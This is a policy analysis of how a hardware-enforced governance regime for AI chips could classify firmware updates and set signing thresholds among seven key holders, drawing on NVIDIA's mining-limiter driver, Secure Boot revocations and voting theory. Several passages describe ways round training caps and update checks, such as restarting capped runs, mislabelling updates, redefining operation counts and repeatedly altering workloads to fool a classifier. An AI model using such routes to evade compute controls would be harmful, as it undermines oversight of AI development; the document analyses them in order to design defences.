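*NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that in March NVIDIA released driver 470.05 to software developers and testers of early Windows versions. The driver added support for GPU computing in the Linux environment built into Windows, but it lacked part of the limiter, so some cards could mine at full speed. TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* quotes NVIDIA spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo as saying that the driver "inadvertently included code used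 for internal development".

NVIDIA had therefore issued a loosening update that it believed was a routine release. The cards accepted the driver because NVIDIA had signed it. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating, and Smith points out that it had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it indefinitely.

NVIDIA could restore the limit only on new cards. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* reports that cards shipped from mid-May required at least driver 466.27, which had an updated limiter. This driver was newer than 470.05 despite its lower number, because NVIDIA develops several driver branches in parallel. A chip that identified the newest driver by its version number would have selected 470.05, the faulty one.

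Requiring a second company's signature would have helped only if that company had tested the driver. The hardware sites HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase discovered the fault when they ran the driver and their cards no longer slowed down.

### Security patches that stop older software

On personal computers, Secure Boot checks the boot loader, a small program that starts the operating system. Microsoft signs its own boot loaders and those of other companies. When one turns out to have a security flaw, Microsoft can add it to a list of revoked programs, and computers with the updated list will not run it. A revocation therefore fixes a security flaw by blocking a program that used to run.

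In August 2024 a Windows security update blocked old, vulnerable boot loaders for Linux, a rival operating system. Microsoft (2024) warned that older Linux installation images might stop working, but meant the update to skip computers with both Windows and Linux installed. The update failed to recognise some of these computers, so their owners could no longer start Linux. Microsoft left the new settings out of its September update. A copy of Microsoft's list of repaired faults, *resolved issues windows 10 22h2*, dates the final fix to 13 May 2025, nine months after the original update. The list also records that some first-generation Surface Hub devices failed to start after a June 2025 security update, with the error "Secure Boot Violation". Microsoft fixed that fault within a week.

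Microsoft made a larger revocation in June 2026, after the security company ESET (2026) found 11 old Microsoft-signed boot loaders that attackers could use to get around Secure Boot. The boot loaders came from legitimate products, including diagnostic tools and Linux distributions. Microsoft revoked all 11, and computers will no longer trust them once the revocation update is installed (CERT/CC, *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass*, 2026).

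If seven key holders controlled Secure Boot, a government that used one of the 11 tools could reasonably call this revocation a new restriction, and another government could just as reasonably call it an urgent repair.

### Comparing permitted uses

A publisher's intentions and labels are unreliable, so the class of an update should depend on its effect. The group can define that effect by comparing the uses a chip permits before and after the update. A "use" means a computation together with its speed and any conditions attached to it. Speed matters because NVIDIA's limiter slowed certain computations without barring any, so a list of permitted computations that ignored speed would have been the same with and without the limiter.

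Let B be the set of uses permitted before the update and A the set permitted after it.

| Change in permitted uses | In set notation | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Some removed, none added | A is a proper subset of B | Tightening |
| Some added, none removed | B is a proper subset of A | Loosening |
| Some added and some removed | Neither set contains the other | Mixed |
| None added or removed | A = B | Routine patch |

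The comparison ignores the size of a change. An update that permits a thousand new uses and removes one is mixed.

Almost no patch would count as routine if the test applied to every possible program, because fixing a crash adds a use and stopping one cloud customer from reading another's data removes one. The group would therefore need to list the properties that its rules govern, such as the number of operations in a training run, the number of connected chips and the reports an owner must file. A patch that leaves all of these unchanged is routine, whatever else it changes.

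The group also has to know what the chip permitted before the update, which can be hard even for whoever signs the software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Eleven Vulnerable UEFI Shims Enable Secure Boot Bypass*, public records of the type of boot loader that Microsoft revoked in 2026 go back only to 2017, and ESET warned that computers still trust an unknown number of older ones.

### A cap, a loophole and a compromise

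The test is simple for a cap on training runs. Lowering the cap only removes permitted runs, and raising it only adds them.

An update that closes a loophole is harder to classify. Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer could stop a run at the cap, save the partly trained model and load it into a "new" run. They suggest delaying data that enters the system from outside. With a delay of three months and a cap of 10²⁶ operations, a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷.

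Suppose the key holders introduced the cap without this delay and now want to add it. Under the test, this is a tightening update because it removes a use that people relied on. A company that adapts models trained elsewhere could no longer load them immediately, even if it never tried to evade the cap. Supporters of the delay would call the update a patch, because the cap was always meant to prevent such runs. Aarne and Petrie expect that rulesets will need patches just to keep implementing the spirit of what states agreed.

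That answer is safer because otherwise two key holders could bar a use they disliked by calling it a loophole. It has little downside if tightening needs three signatures and a patch needs two. But if tightening needs all seven, a government whose developers exploit the loophole can keep it open by refusing to sign.

A compromise between cautious and ambitious states might raise the cap from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations but require a report on every run above 10²⁵.

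| Size of training run | Before the update | After the update | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²⁵ | Permitted | Permitted | None |
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | Permitted without a report | Permitted only with a report | Removes a use |
| 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | Barred | Permitted with a report | Adds a use |
| Above 10²⁷ | Barred | Barred | None |

This update is mixed. If the reporting duty started at 10²⁶ instead, the update would only loosen restrictions, because it would require reports only for runs that nobody could carry out before.

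### Comparing numbers and comparing programs

If the rule is a number in a parameter file, like the one Petrie and Aarne propose, a chip can classify a change by comparing the old and new values. If there are several limits, the chip compares each one, and the update is mixed if some become stricter and others more permissive. This works as long as raising a given number always tightens the restriction or always loosens it.

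No automatic checker can correctly classify every update if updates can contain arbitrary code. This follows from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. For example, an update could run another program and raise the training cap only if that program finishes. To classify the update, the checker would have to determine whether the other program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this for all programs.

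The theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory. A real chip has finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through all its possible states, but there are far too many.

Petrie and Aarne doubt that the theorem matters much for monitoring what AI chips do, because a guarantee processor can record operations as they happen instead of predicting them. Key holders who classify an update can't do this, because they must decide before the chips install it. They could apply the proposed rules to records of last year's computations and see which computations the rules would have stopped. This would reveal many accidental restrictions, but not a loosening that permits something nobody has yet tried.

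The theorem allows for a cautious checker that sometimes gives no answer. If the checker proves that a patch leaves the permitted uses unchanged, the patch needs two signatures. Otherwise, people have to examine it. Designers could make such proofs easier by writing the rules in a deliberately limited language. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar approach for AI workloads, in which the programming tools can rule out loops whose behaviour depends on the data. But a very limited language may not be able to express some rules the key holders want.

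### Letting the proposer decide

Somebody has to apply the test, however precise it is. In 2020, members of the Security Council disagreed about whether the US could use snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, even though the procedure had written rules.

In the simplest arrangement, whoever proposes an update labels it. The proposer knows the code best and can keep a security flaw secret while preparing the repair. But a proposer who wants to raise a cap and can't find five signatures could hide the change in a patch that needs two. A company that writes firmware for the key holders could also use a false label to help a customer.

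The signers might notice a false label, but with a two-signature threshold only two of them have to sign, and the proposer may be one. They could also miss an honest mistake, as NVIDIA's driver shows. Penalties for false labels would discourage deliberate cheating, but if an owner used a mislabelled patch to train a barred model, the model would still exist after the group discovered the fraud.

### Letting the chip decide

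A chip that classifies updates by comparing parameter files applies the same test to every update, so political allies get no special treatment. But the classifications are only as reliable as the test, and the people who write it could leave a gap that they know how to exploit to get an update misclassified.

Outsiders could look for gaps too. A dishonest proposer could keep altering a mislabelled update until a public classifier accepts it. Petrie and Aarne describe this problem for software that judges whether a workload breaks the rules, which an adversary can get past by repeatedly altering a forbidden workload. Keeping the software's logic secret would make this harder, but secrecy is difficult to maintain against states and incompatible with agreements that rely on openness.

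Two rival classifiers would be harder to fool than one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that mutually distrustful blocs could each build a security processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors' outputs didn't match. If the two classified an update differently, the chip could require more signatures instead of locking.

The chip must also compare each update with the right earlier release. Suppose release 41 set the training cap at 10²⁶ operations and release 42 lowered it to 10²⁵. Three key holders then sign release 43, which sets the cap at 3 × 10²⁵. Compared with release 42, this is a loosening update and needs five signatures. But a chip whose owner skipped release 42 compares the new cap with 10²⁶ and classifies release 43 as a tightening update, which needs only three. The chip accepts release 43, and its rollback protection then blocks release 42.

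Three key holders could use this method to let a friendly company avoid the lower cap. Designers could prevent it by requiring chips to install every rule change in order, much as devices using The Update Framework check each new root file in turn.

### Letting a technical panel decide

A panel of engineers could read the code, run it on test chips, judge cases that no automatic checker can settle, and publish its reasons. HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase caught NVIDIA's mistake with a simple practical test, so a small panel might prevent many accidental changes.

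Governments that chose most of the panel's members could use it to lower the thresholds for their own updates. If five engineers decided by majority, a state that wanted to raise the cap would need three of them to call the change a patch, and then two signatures. Pressuring three engineers may be easier than persuading five governments. Engineers employed by chipmakers might also favour updates that increase sales. Any panel member could do harm without voting, by passing details of an unrepaired flaw to an intelligence agency or delaying a decision past a deadline.

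Experts can also miss subtle sabotage. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two US encryption standards. They suggest that international teams designing chip security should justify every design choice in detail, so that a choice with a hidden purpose stands out. A panel could demand the same from anyone who proposes an update. This would take time, so the panel would need a deadline and a rule for updates it hadn't classified by then.

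### Letting the key holders vote

The key holders could vote on the class of each update. This gives the decision to the governments it affects, but each would probably vote for whichever class helped its side.

A low voting threshold would make this especially dangerous. Suppose four of the seven signers can declare an update a routine patch, while raising the training cap takes five signatures. Four signers who want to raise the cap could vote to call the change a patch and then sign it as one.

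If c votes can place an update in a class that needs x signatures, a coalition needs as many members as the larger of c and x to pass it. Here c is four and x is two, so four members can pass a loosening update by classifying it as a patch. To protect the five-signature threshold for loosening, classifying an update as a patch would also have to require five votes. The vote would then be nearly useless as a shortcut, because five key holders could already sign the update as a loosening one.

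None of the four methods is good enough alone. The chip is the best option for classifying changes to numbers. A panel is better than the proposer or the voters for classifying changes to code, provided that all the rival blocs have members on it and that a bare majority can't lower the threshold for an update.

### Sending doubtful updates to the highest threshold

The group could require any mixed or disputed update to meet the highest threshold for rule changes, which is five signatures in this example. This would stop key holders from hiding a loosening change inside a tightening one. Otherwise, three of them might lower the cap and, in the same update, exempt the kind of model their own companies train. Under this rule, they would need two more signatures for that update, or they could drop the exemption and lower the cap with three.

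Genuine compromises, including the higher cap with a reporting duty, would need five signatures too. The group could split that update in two, but this would risk the bargain, because three key holders might pass the reporting duty and then never sign the higher cap.

If a single key holder can send an update to the highest threshold by disputing its class, any opponent of a lower cap can raise the number of signatures required from three to five. Requiring three key holders to join a dispute doesn't solve the problem. If three support a lower cap and four oppose it, the four can still dispute the update's class, and the supporters again need five signatures. The lower threshold for tightening would then help only when the other key holders were absent or didn't care.

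The group could reduce this problem by barring disputes over changes to a parameter file, since the chip can classify those changes reliably. For other updates, it could require an objector to identify a use that the update adds or removes, and the panel could test that claim within two days.

### Urgent repairs that have to stay secret

The highest-threshold rule does the most harm when a repair is urgent. Microsoft's June 2026 revocation would be a tightening update under the comparison test, but a key holder that relied on one of the revoked tools might well dispute that the revocation was a patch. Microsoft didn't need other signatures, and it issued the revocation on 9 June, the day CERT/CC published its notice. ESET announced its findings on 14 July.

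If the same repair needed five signatures, at least five governments would want to examine it first. The flaw being repaired might let a chip's owner escape a training cap, so any of them could exploit it on its own AI chips before the others had the repair. Even if nobody explained the flaw, a government's engineers might find it by comparing the old code with the new.

With a threshold of two signatures, fewer governments would know about the flaw. But if the two signing governments were allies, they could delay the repair and exploit the flaw together. Requiring one signature from each of two rival blocs would be safer.

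The group could also limit emergency repairs, perhaps by letting two rival signers remove uses but never add them, and by requiring five signatures to keep a repair beyond 60 days. The mistakes by NVIDIA and Microsoft support treating removals and additions differently. NVIDIA couldn't take back the driver that removed its mining limit, whereas Microsoft could omit the settings that blocked Linux from the next monthly update it released.

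Mistaken restrictions can be hard to undo, though. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* warns that if a computer can't start after an earlier set of revocations, its existing recovery disks may not start it either. Some devices also fail while installing the revocations. An emergency repair for AI chips would therefore need a recovery method that the group had tested in advance.

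If the repair lapses after 60 days, the hole reopens when many more people know about it. But if the repair stays by default, two signers can impose a permanent restriction by calling it a repair. A group could let the repair lapse only after the panel had confirmed that a replacement closed the same hole. That would give the panel considerable power, but it would avoid both reopening a known hole and imposing a permanent restriction that five governments had never approved.

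### Changing the keys, thresholds and definitions

A change to the list of keys doesn't immediately alter what a chip may run, so the comparison test would class the change as a routine patch, even though it can determine which later restrictions the chip accepts.

Microsoft's replacement of its 2011 Secure Boot certificates illustrates this. The certificates identify the keys that computers trust. Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that the certificate needed for revocation updates expired on 24 June 2026, and that a meaningful number of computers still lacked its replacement. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* explains that these computers continue to start and receive ordinary Windows updates, but can't receive new revocations. An owner without the new certificates would notice no difference, but the computer would still run boot loaders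 that Microsoft revoked later.

Changes to keys, thresholds and class definitions therefore need their own class. The group has to define this class by which part of the system an update changes, because comparing permitted uses can't detect these updates.

As with The Update Framework's root role, a low threshold for this class would make all the other thresholds ineffective. If two signatures were enough, two key holders could replace the other five holders' keys or lower the loosening threshold. They could also reclassify a training cap as a maintenance setting and then raise it with a routine patch, because the firmware would no longer treat the change as loosening, which requires five signatures. This class therefore needs at least five signatures, and the group could choose six, as it might for root keys.

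The class also has to cover changes to the classifier, the rules for disputes, the appointment of the panel and the units in which chips measure computation. For example, an update could count each low-precision operation as half an operation. The cap in the parameter file would still be 10²⁶, so a chip that compares only the numbers would detect no change. But a developer who uses low-precision arithmetic could train with twice as many operations as before.

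A change to the definitions can favour one side even if it only moves updates to a higher threshold. For example, if three key holders could move cap reductions into the class that needs five signatures, they could protect their companies from new limits without changing any cap.

A high threshold for changing the definitions makes outdated ones hard to correct. If six signatures are needed, two key holders can preserve a definition by refusing to sign. Suppose developers find a way to build powerful models that falls outside the agreed definition of a training run. The cap would no longer limit this method, and a government that benefits from it would need only one ally to block a correction.

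## How the cases compare, and what thresholds do among seven key holders

Even a group that could classify every update correctly would have to choose a threshold for each class. The table shows how ten existing or proposed arrangements divide the power to restrict and release, and what someone who objects to the outcome can do.

| System | Who can tighten | Who can loosen | If nobody acts | Does the restriction expire? | Way out for objectors |
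|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG, basic scheme | All key holders | All key holders | The chips lock | The whole ruleset does, for example after three months | Make or buy chips without the hardware |
| Off-switch licences from any one of five states | All five, by refusing to sign | Any one, by signing | The chip stops | No | Make or buy chips without the circuit |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, covered chips | Commerce Department | Commerce, 30 days after notifying Congress | No licence, so no export | No | Buy chips made elsewhere |
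| The Update Framework at Sigstore | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Installed software keeps running | Only the signatures do | Stop using Sigstore |
| Lido's GateSeal | 3 of 6 committee members | Token holders | Withdrawals restart | Yes, within 14 days | Withdraw after the pause |
| Arbitrum's April freeze | 9 of 12 council members | Token holders | The assets stay frozen | No | Move other assets elsewhere |
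| UN snapback on Iran | One participating state, if the Council fails to continue the relief | 9 of 15 votes and no veto | The sanctions stay | No | Refuse to apply them |
| Whaling ban | Three-quarters of votes | Three-quarters of votes | The ban stays | No | Object in time, or leave |
| EU freeze of Russian assets before December 2025 | All 27 governments | Any one, at renewal | The freeze ends | Yes, every six months | Refuse the next renewal |
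| EU freeze since December 2025 | Qualified majority | Qualified majority, on a Commission proposal | The freeze continues | No | Sue in the EU's courts |

In seven of the ten rows, inaction keeps a restriction in place or stops the chips. These systems aren't a random sample, so the count proves little about how groups usually behave. But it fits the history of the whaling ban, which shows that thresholds alone don't determine how easily a restriction ends.

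Lido lets a small committee act fast, but only for a short time and over a few functions. By contrast, one state could use snapback to bring back open-ended sanctions, and a single department could refuse exports indefinitely under the AI OVERWATCH Act.

Loosening is easier than tightening in only two rows of the table, and they give little support for such a rule. Nobody has built the off-switch, and the EU no longer lets a single government release its largest block of frozen assets.

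The cases also differ in how quickly members can leave. Japan left the Whaling Commission within a year of losing a vote, but leaving a chip agreement might take many years, so objectors would have more reason to care about its thresholds.

### Four schemes for seven key holders

Suppose seven key holders control a cap on training runs. Each scheme's name below gives the number of signatures needed to tighten the cap, then the number needed to loosen it. In the 30-day scheme, three holders can impose a restriction, but the chips return to their previous rules after 30 days unless five holders sign to extend it. The calculations assume that lifting the restriction early also takes five signatures.

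| Scheme | Signatures to tighten | Refusals that block tightening | Signatures to loosen | Refusals that block loosening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 3/6 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 6/3 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 30-day | 3 at first, 5 to extend | 5 at first, 3 for an extension | 5 before day 30, none after | 3 before day 30 |

Under 3/6, three holders can restrict everyone, and any two can then keep the restriction in place by refusing to sign its removal. If one of the original three changes its mind and joins the four who objected, they have only five of the six signatures needed to lift it.

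Under 5/5, five holders must agree to impose a restriction, but three can keep it in place by refusing to lift it. Under 6/3, imposing a restriction takes six supporters and keeping it takes five, because any three opponents can lift it. Of the four schemes, only the 30-day one requires more support to keep a restriction than to impose it.

### How often each threshold would fail

The following error rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured how governments would sign such updates. If each holder signs with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least k of the seven sign is the sum of C(7, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)⁷⁻ʲ over all j from k to 7, where C(7, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders from seven.

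Suppose each holder backs an unjustified restriction with probability 0.1 and a needed one with probability 0.7.

| Signatures needed | An unjustified restriction passes | A needed restriction fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 35% |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 67% |

The last column also applies to releases. If each holder backs lifting a mistaken restriction with probability 0.7, the attempt fails 67% of the time under 3/6, 35% under 5/5 and 2.9% under 6/3. The actual failure rate under 3/6 is probably higher, because the three holders who imposed the restriction are probably less willing than the others to admit a mistake.

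The 30-day scheme handles mistaken restrictions better. If the holders who would lift the restriction refuse to extend it and all the others sign, each holder signs with probability 0.3, and the extension gets its five signatures only 2.9% of the time. The 5/5 scheme also requires five signatures, but it leaves the mistaken restriction in place 35% of the time because opponents have to collect the signatures to lift it.

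Expiry can end a restriction that is still needed. If a restriction is needed and no holder changes its mind, there is a 32% chance that exactly three or four holders support it, so that it starts and then lapses after 30 days. Under 5/5 it would never have started. The 30-day scheme therefore gives a month of protection in those cases, but it also imposes an unnecessary month of restriction in about 2.6% of the cases where there is no danger.

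Small error rates add up if proposals are frequent. With 20 unjustified proposals, the chance that at least one would pass is about 41% with a threshold of three and about 0.4% with a threshold of five. Under 3/6, each mistake that passed would be hard to remove.

### Allies who sign together

Governments don't decide independently. Suppose three of the seven are close allies and always sign together. If this bloc backs an unjustified restriction with probability 0.1, and each of the other four independently does so with the same probability, the restriction passes 10.3% of the time with a threshold of three, compared with 2.6% if all seven decided independently. With a threshold of five, it still passes rarely, 0.5% of the time, but that is about 30 times as often as if all seven decided independently.

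Under 3/6, the bloc can impose restrictions without anyone else's signature and prevent their removal. Under 6/3, it can lift any restriction and block every new one. Under 5/5, it can block any change but needs two more signatures to make one. In the 30-day scheme, it can restrict everyone for a month by itself, and for much longer if it can start again on day 31. The scheme therefore needs a limit on repeated use, like Lido's.

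A threshold protects the other holders only if it is larger than the biggest likely alliance, and alliances can change after the chips leave the factory. Suppose three of the seven holders are allied, and the other four split into a rival bloc of three and one neutral state. A threshold of four would let the neutral state decide every dispute between the blocs. With a threshold of five, neither bloc could pass anything without a signature from the other.

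Most theories of voting treat each additional vote as further evidence that a decision is right. *When Consensus Acquits* drops this assumption for courts where someone may have captured the judges. Unanimity can then be a warning sign, and the best rule may be to acquit when a unanimous vote to convict is suspect and to convict when a few judges dissent. The paper's example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court. Key holders would be unlikely to reject an update because everyone had signed it, but signatures from three rivals are better evidence of a real danger than signatures from three allies. A chip could require at least one signature from each bloc, provided the key holders kept the list of blocs up to date.

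### Why the signing groups should overlap

If tightening needs t of n signatures and loosening needs l, two groups with no members in common can keep undoing each other's updates unless t + l is greater than n. When it is, any group large enough to tighten shares at least t + l − n members with any group large enough to loosen. With seven key holders, the minimum overlap is three under 5/5 and two under both 3/6 and 6/3.

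When the groups must overlap, at least one holder would have to sign both of the opposing updates, which an honest holder wouldn't do. If up to f holders might sign anything, t + l must be greater than n + f to guarantee that the overlap includes an honest holder. With seven holders, 3/6 can therefore tolerate one dishonest holder and 5/5 can tolerate two.

The condition doesn't stop two groups from signing different restrictions. Under 3/6, A, B and C could require a report on every large run while D, E and F lowered the cap, and both groups could number their update release 42. A chip that installed one would reject the other. Designers could instead have chips combine tightening updates and permit only what both allow, though the result might be stricter than any holder wanted.

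The overlap condition also determines whether a stable numerical cap exists. Suppose the seven governments' preferred caps are 10²³, 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁶, 10²⁷, 10²⁸ and 10²⁹ operations, and each government prefers caps closer to its own.

| Signatures to tighten and loosen | Caps that nobody can change |
|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ |
| 4 and 4 | 10²⁶ |
| 5 and 5 | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ |
| 6 and 3 | 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ |
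| 3 and 4 | None |

In the last row, three holders can lower any cap above 10²⁵ and four can raise any cap below 10²⁶, so the cap never settles. The choice of thresholds largely determines whose preferences count. The 3/6 scheme leaves the cap close to what the second or third most cautious government wants, and 6/3 leaves it close to what the second or third most permissive one wants.

### Neutrality and the cost of bargaining

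In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must treat both options alike, which is called neutrality, and must treat all voters alike. A voter's switch to an option must never hurt that option's result, and a single changed vote must break a tie.

Among seven holders, only thresholds of four in both directions meet May's conditions. The 5/5 scheme favours whichever rule is already in force, even though tightening and loosening need the same number of holders. May's theorem doesn't show that neutrality is desirable, and a group that fears one kind of mistake more than the other has a reason to give it up.

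The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explain what a group gains and loses by raising a threshold in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They add together two costs that a member can expect:

- External costs come from decisions that others make against the member's interests. They fall as the threshold rises, and reach zero when every member must agree.
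- Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the threshold, and rise steeply near unanimity.

The best threshold has the lowest total cost. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the book, points out that a group considering decision costs alone would let one person decide. A single company that signs all its own firmware has the advantage of low decision costs.

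Decision costs rise steeply near unanimity because members have fewer ways to replace a partner who demands too much. Suppose one of the seven governments asks for a trade concession in return for its signature. With a threshold of three, 20 different groups of the other governments could pass the update without it. With a threshold of five, six groups could, with six only one could, and with seven none could. A 3/6 rule therefore invites hard bargaining over releases, and a 6/3 rule invites it over restrictions.

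Buchanan and Tullock argue that different acts need different thresholds. They expect people to demand near-unanimity for decisions that restrict established property rights, as when a town needs almost all the neighbours to agree before changing the permitted use of a plot. This supports 6/3, since a tightening update restricts chips that people have already bought. But in their theory a person also compares the costs of collective action with the costs of leaving others free. If an unrestricted training run could cause a catastrophe, the cost of leaving others free is very high, and an owner might reasonably accept a lower threshold for tightening.

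### When one mistake costs more than the other

*The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) shows how to calculate the best threshold from the cost of each mistake. The group should act if the evidence in the votes outweighs the relative cost of acting wrongly. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) gives its own proof of this rule. The rule assumes that members share the same aims, judge independently and vote according to their own evidence.

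Here, the weight of a mistake is the harm it does multiplied by how often the situation arises. For each threshold among the seven key holders, the table shows how many times as much an unneeded restriction must weigh as a missed one for that threshold to be the best. Both columns assume that each holder backs a needed restriction with probability 0.7.

| Signatures to tighten | Each holder backs unneeded restrictions 10% of the time | Each holder backs unneeded restrictions 30% of the time |
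|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 to 4.2 | 0.08 to 0.43 |
| 4 | 4.2 to 89 | 0.43 to 2.3 |
| 5 | 89 to about 1,900 | 2.3 to 13 |
| 6 | About 1,900 to 39,000 | 13 to 69 |

If both mistakes do equal harm but nine out of ten proposed restrictions are unneeded, the ratio is nine. The best threshold is then four if the holders rarely sign by mistake, and five if they do so 30% of the time. The best threshold therefore depends on the holders' judgement, which the drafters would have to guess.

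In the 30% column, the holders are equally likely to be right in both situations. If both mistakes are also equally serious, the best threshold is four, a simple majority. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that a simple majority is best for any odd-sized group under the same conditions.

The theory also helps to test pairs of thresholds. If a restriction needs three supporters to be imposed, it should end when only two remain. If the other five key holders all favour lifting it, they can provide five signatures. The loosening threshold consistent with a tightening threshold of t is therefore n − t + 1, which makes 3/5 the consistent version of a cautious scheme. This pair also just meets the overlap condition.

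The sixth signature in 3/6 instead protects whatever restriction is already in place, even when the key holders' current judgement would not justify imposing it. The 5/5 scheme protects the existing rule against both tightening and loosening, since the consistent partner of five is three. A group may have good reasons to want stability, such as avoiding the burden of frequent changes, but it shouldn't mistake stability for caution about AI.

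The best rule also gives more weight to holders with better judgment. A holder who was right 95% of the time, whether or not a restriction was needed, would deserve almost twice the weight of one who backed 70% of needed restrictions and 10% of unneeded ones. Every government with a large intelligence service would probably claim the extra weight, which is a practical reason for equal votes.

### Signing against one's own evidence

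A holder's signature changes the outcome only if the others are exactly one short of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is five, needed and unneeded restrictions are equally common, and blocking a needed one does as much harm as passing an unneeded one. Suppose also that each holder, judging independently, supports needed restrictions 70% of the time and unneeded ones 10% of the time. If a government's own experts see no danger, its signature still matters only when exactly four others sign. In that case, four of the seven holders have seen evidence of danger, and the odds that the restriction is needed are 89 to 1, so the government should sign despite its own evidence.

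If every government reasons this way, five signatures are no longer five independent judgements. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that when votes count equally and the threshold is fixed, honest voting is rational for everyone only if that threshold is the best available.

The problem is worst under unanimity. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who reason this way and finds that a unanimity rule may often lead to both kinds of mistake. The chance of convicting an innocent defendant may even rise as the jury grows. This weakens the assumption that a unanimously approved ruleset must be well justified.

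Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) replies by defending unanimity, taking account of mistrials and discussion among jurors. Governments would also talk before signing, and could try again if they failed to agree. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six people. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information suggested innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. The groups' decisions matched the theory less well.

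These models apply only partly to key holders because they assume everyone wants the same result. A government that refuses to sign may believe the danger is real but expect its own company to win the race. Discussion won't remove that conflict of interest, and a higher threshold gives such a government more power to block a decision.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-meaning governments make mistakes more often when each can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value with some error, and the most optimistic member acts. The group therefore acts too often, and adding members makes this worse.

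Suppose each of the seven holders has a 10% chance of backing an unjustified restriction. If any one of them could impose it alone, it would pass 52% of the time, compared with 10% if only one named holder had that power. Letting any holder tighten restrictions is therefore riskier than appointing a single regulator with the same judgement, though a single regulator would be easier to capture. Requiring three signatures lowers the chance to 2.6%. Both the 52% and 2.6% figures assume that the holders decide independently.

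Bostrom and colleagues point out that a veto causes the same problem in reverse, since the most pessimistic member can stop something worthwhile. They give the UN Security Council as an example. If all seven key holders had to agree, a needed restriction would fail 92% of the time. The 3/6 scheme has both problems in a mild form, because three holders can restrict too readily and two can wrongly block a release.

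They suggest that members share their evidence, consider that they might be the outlier, or hold a majority vote. The third signer under 3/6 could apply the second suggestion by asking why four others haven't signed. If half of proposed restrictions were needed, three signatures would imply an 81% chance that this one was. If only one in ten were needed, the chance would be 32%, and the third signer should hesitate.

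Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge that lone dissenters have often done good, and that a vote limited to those able to act may leave out the people most affected. A majority vote of seven key holders would leave people out in the same way, since most people who depend on AI chips would have no key.

### The case for a cautious ratchet

There is a strong case for letting three holders act quickly. An unneeded limit usually only delays a training run, but a limit imposed too late can't undo a run that has finished. A high threshold would also let the governments whose companies are ahead control the rules meant for them.

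The case for requiring six signatures to loosen restrictions is weaker. If restrictions are acceptable because the group can reverse them, making them hard to reverse removes part of the justification. The UN committee on Iraq showed how readily a state with the power to withhold approval can use it for unrelated purposes. The 3/5 and 30-day schemes offer the same speed with less risk that two holders will keep a mistaken restriction in place for years.

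The better argument for requiring six signatures is that it assures each state that its rivals can't easily free themselves from the restrictions. This matters most if even a brief relaxation could be decisive. Aarne and Petrie consider a case in which breaking the rules for a short time, perhaps hours, would be enough to gain a lasting advantage. They didn't find it particularly plausible in April 2025, though AI systems have become much more capable since then.

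### The case for equal thresholds

Equal thresholds remove the incentive to disguise a loosening update as a tightening one, or the reverse. The group still has to separate rule changes from routine patches, but a compromise that raises a cap and adds a reporting duty needs no special treatment. A government also doesn't have to predict whether it will later want stricter or looser rules.

A high threshold for loosening also helps a state that has secretly escaped the rules, because it can refuse to release the others. A model in Aarne and Petrie's appendix shows why this might matter. In the model, two rivals have agreed to limit AI development. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, while losing a race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Being the first to cheat is worth more than keeping the agreement if W × (1 − D) × P is greater than 1, where W is the value of winning, D is the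 chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and P is the cheat's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe.

With W at 1.5 and D at 10%, cheating is worthwhile once P exceeds 74%. Under 3/6, a cheat needs only one ally to keep everyone else restricted, whereas under 5/5 it needs two. If needing one fewer ally raised P from 70% to 80%, the value of cheating would rise from about 0.95 to 1.08, and the agreement would no longer be stable. The model is very simple, and Aarne and Petrie note that states would probably prefer defeat to destruction, so cheating could be more tempting than it is in the model.

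The main weakness of 5/5 is that it makes the rules hard to change. In the illustration, a needed restriction fails to pass 35% of the time, and three supporters could keep a poor first ruleset in place. Thresholds of 4/4 would reduce both problems, but a bloc of three would need only one more signature to change the rules, and one government's change of mind could reverse them.

### The case for making restrictions harder

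Key holders restrict other people's computing as well as their own. A hospital or a small country may have no key but depend on chips it can't easily replace. Requiring six signatures to tighten the cap makes it difficult for an alliance to restrict a commercial rival by claiming a danger. It could also persuade more states to join. A cap that is hard to tighten but covers most of the world's AI chips might prevent more of the dangerous runs than a flexible cap that covers only half of them.

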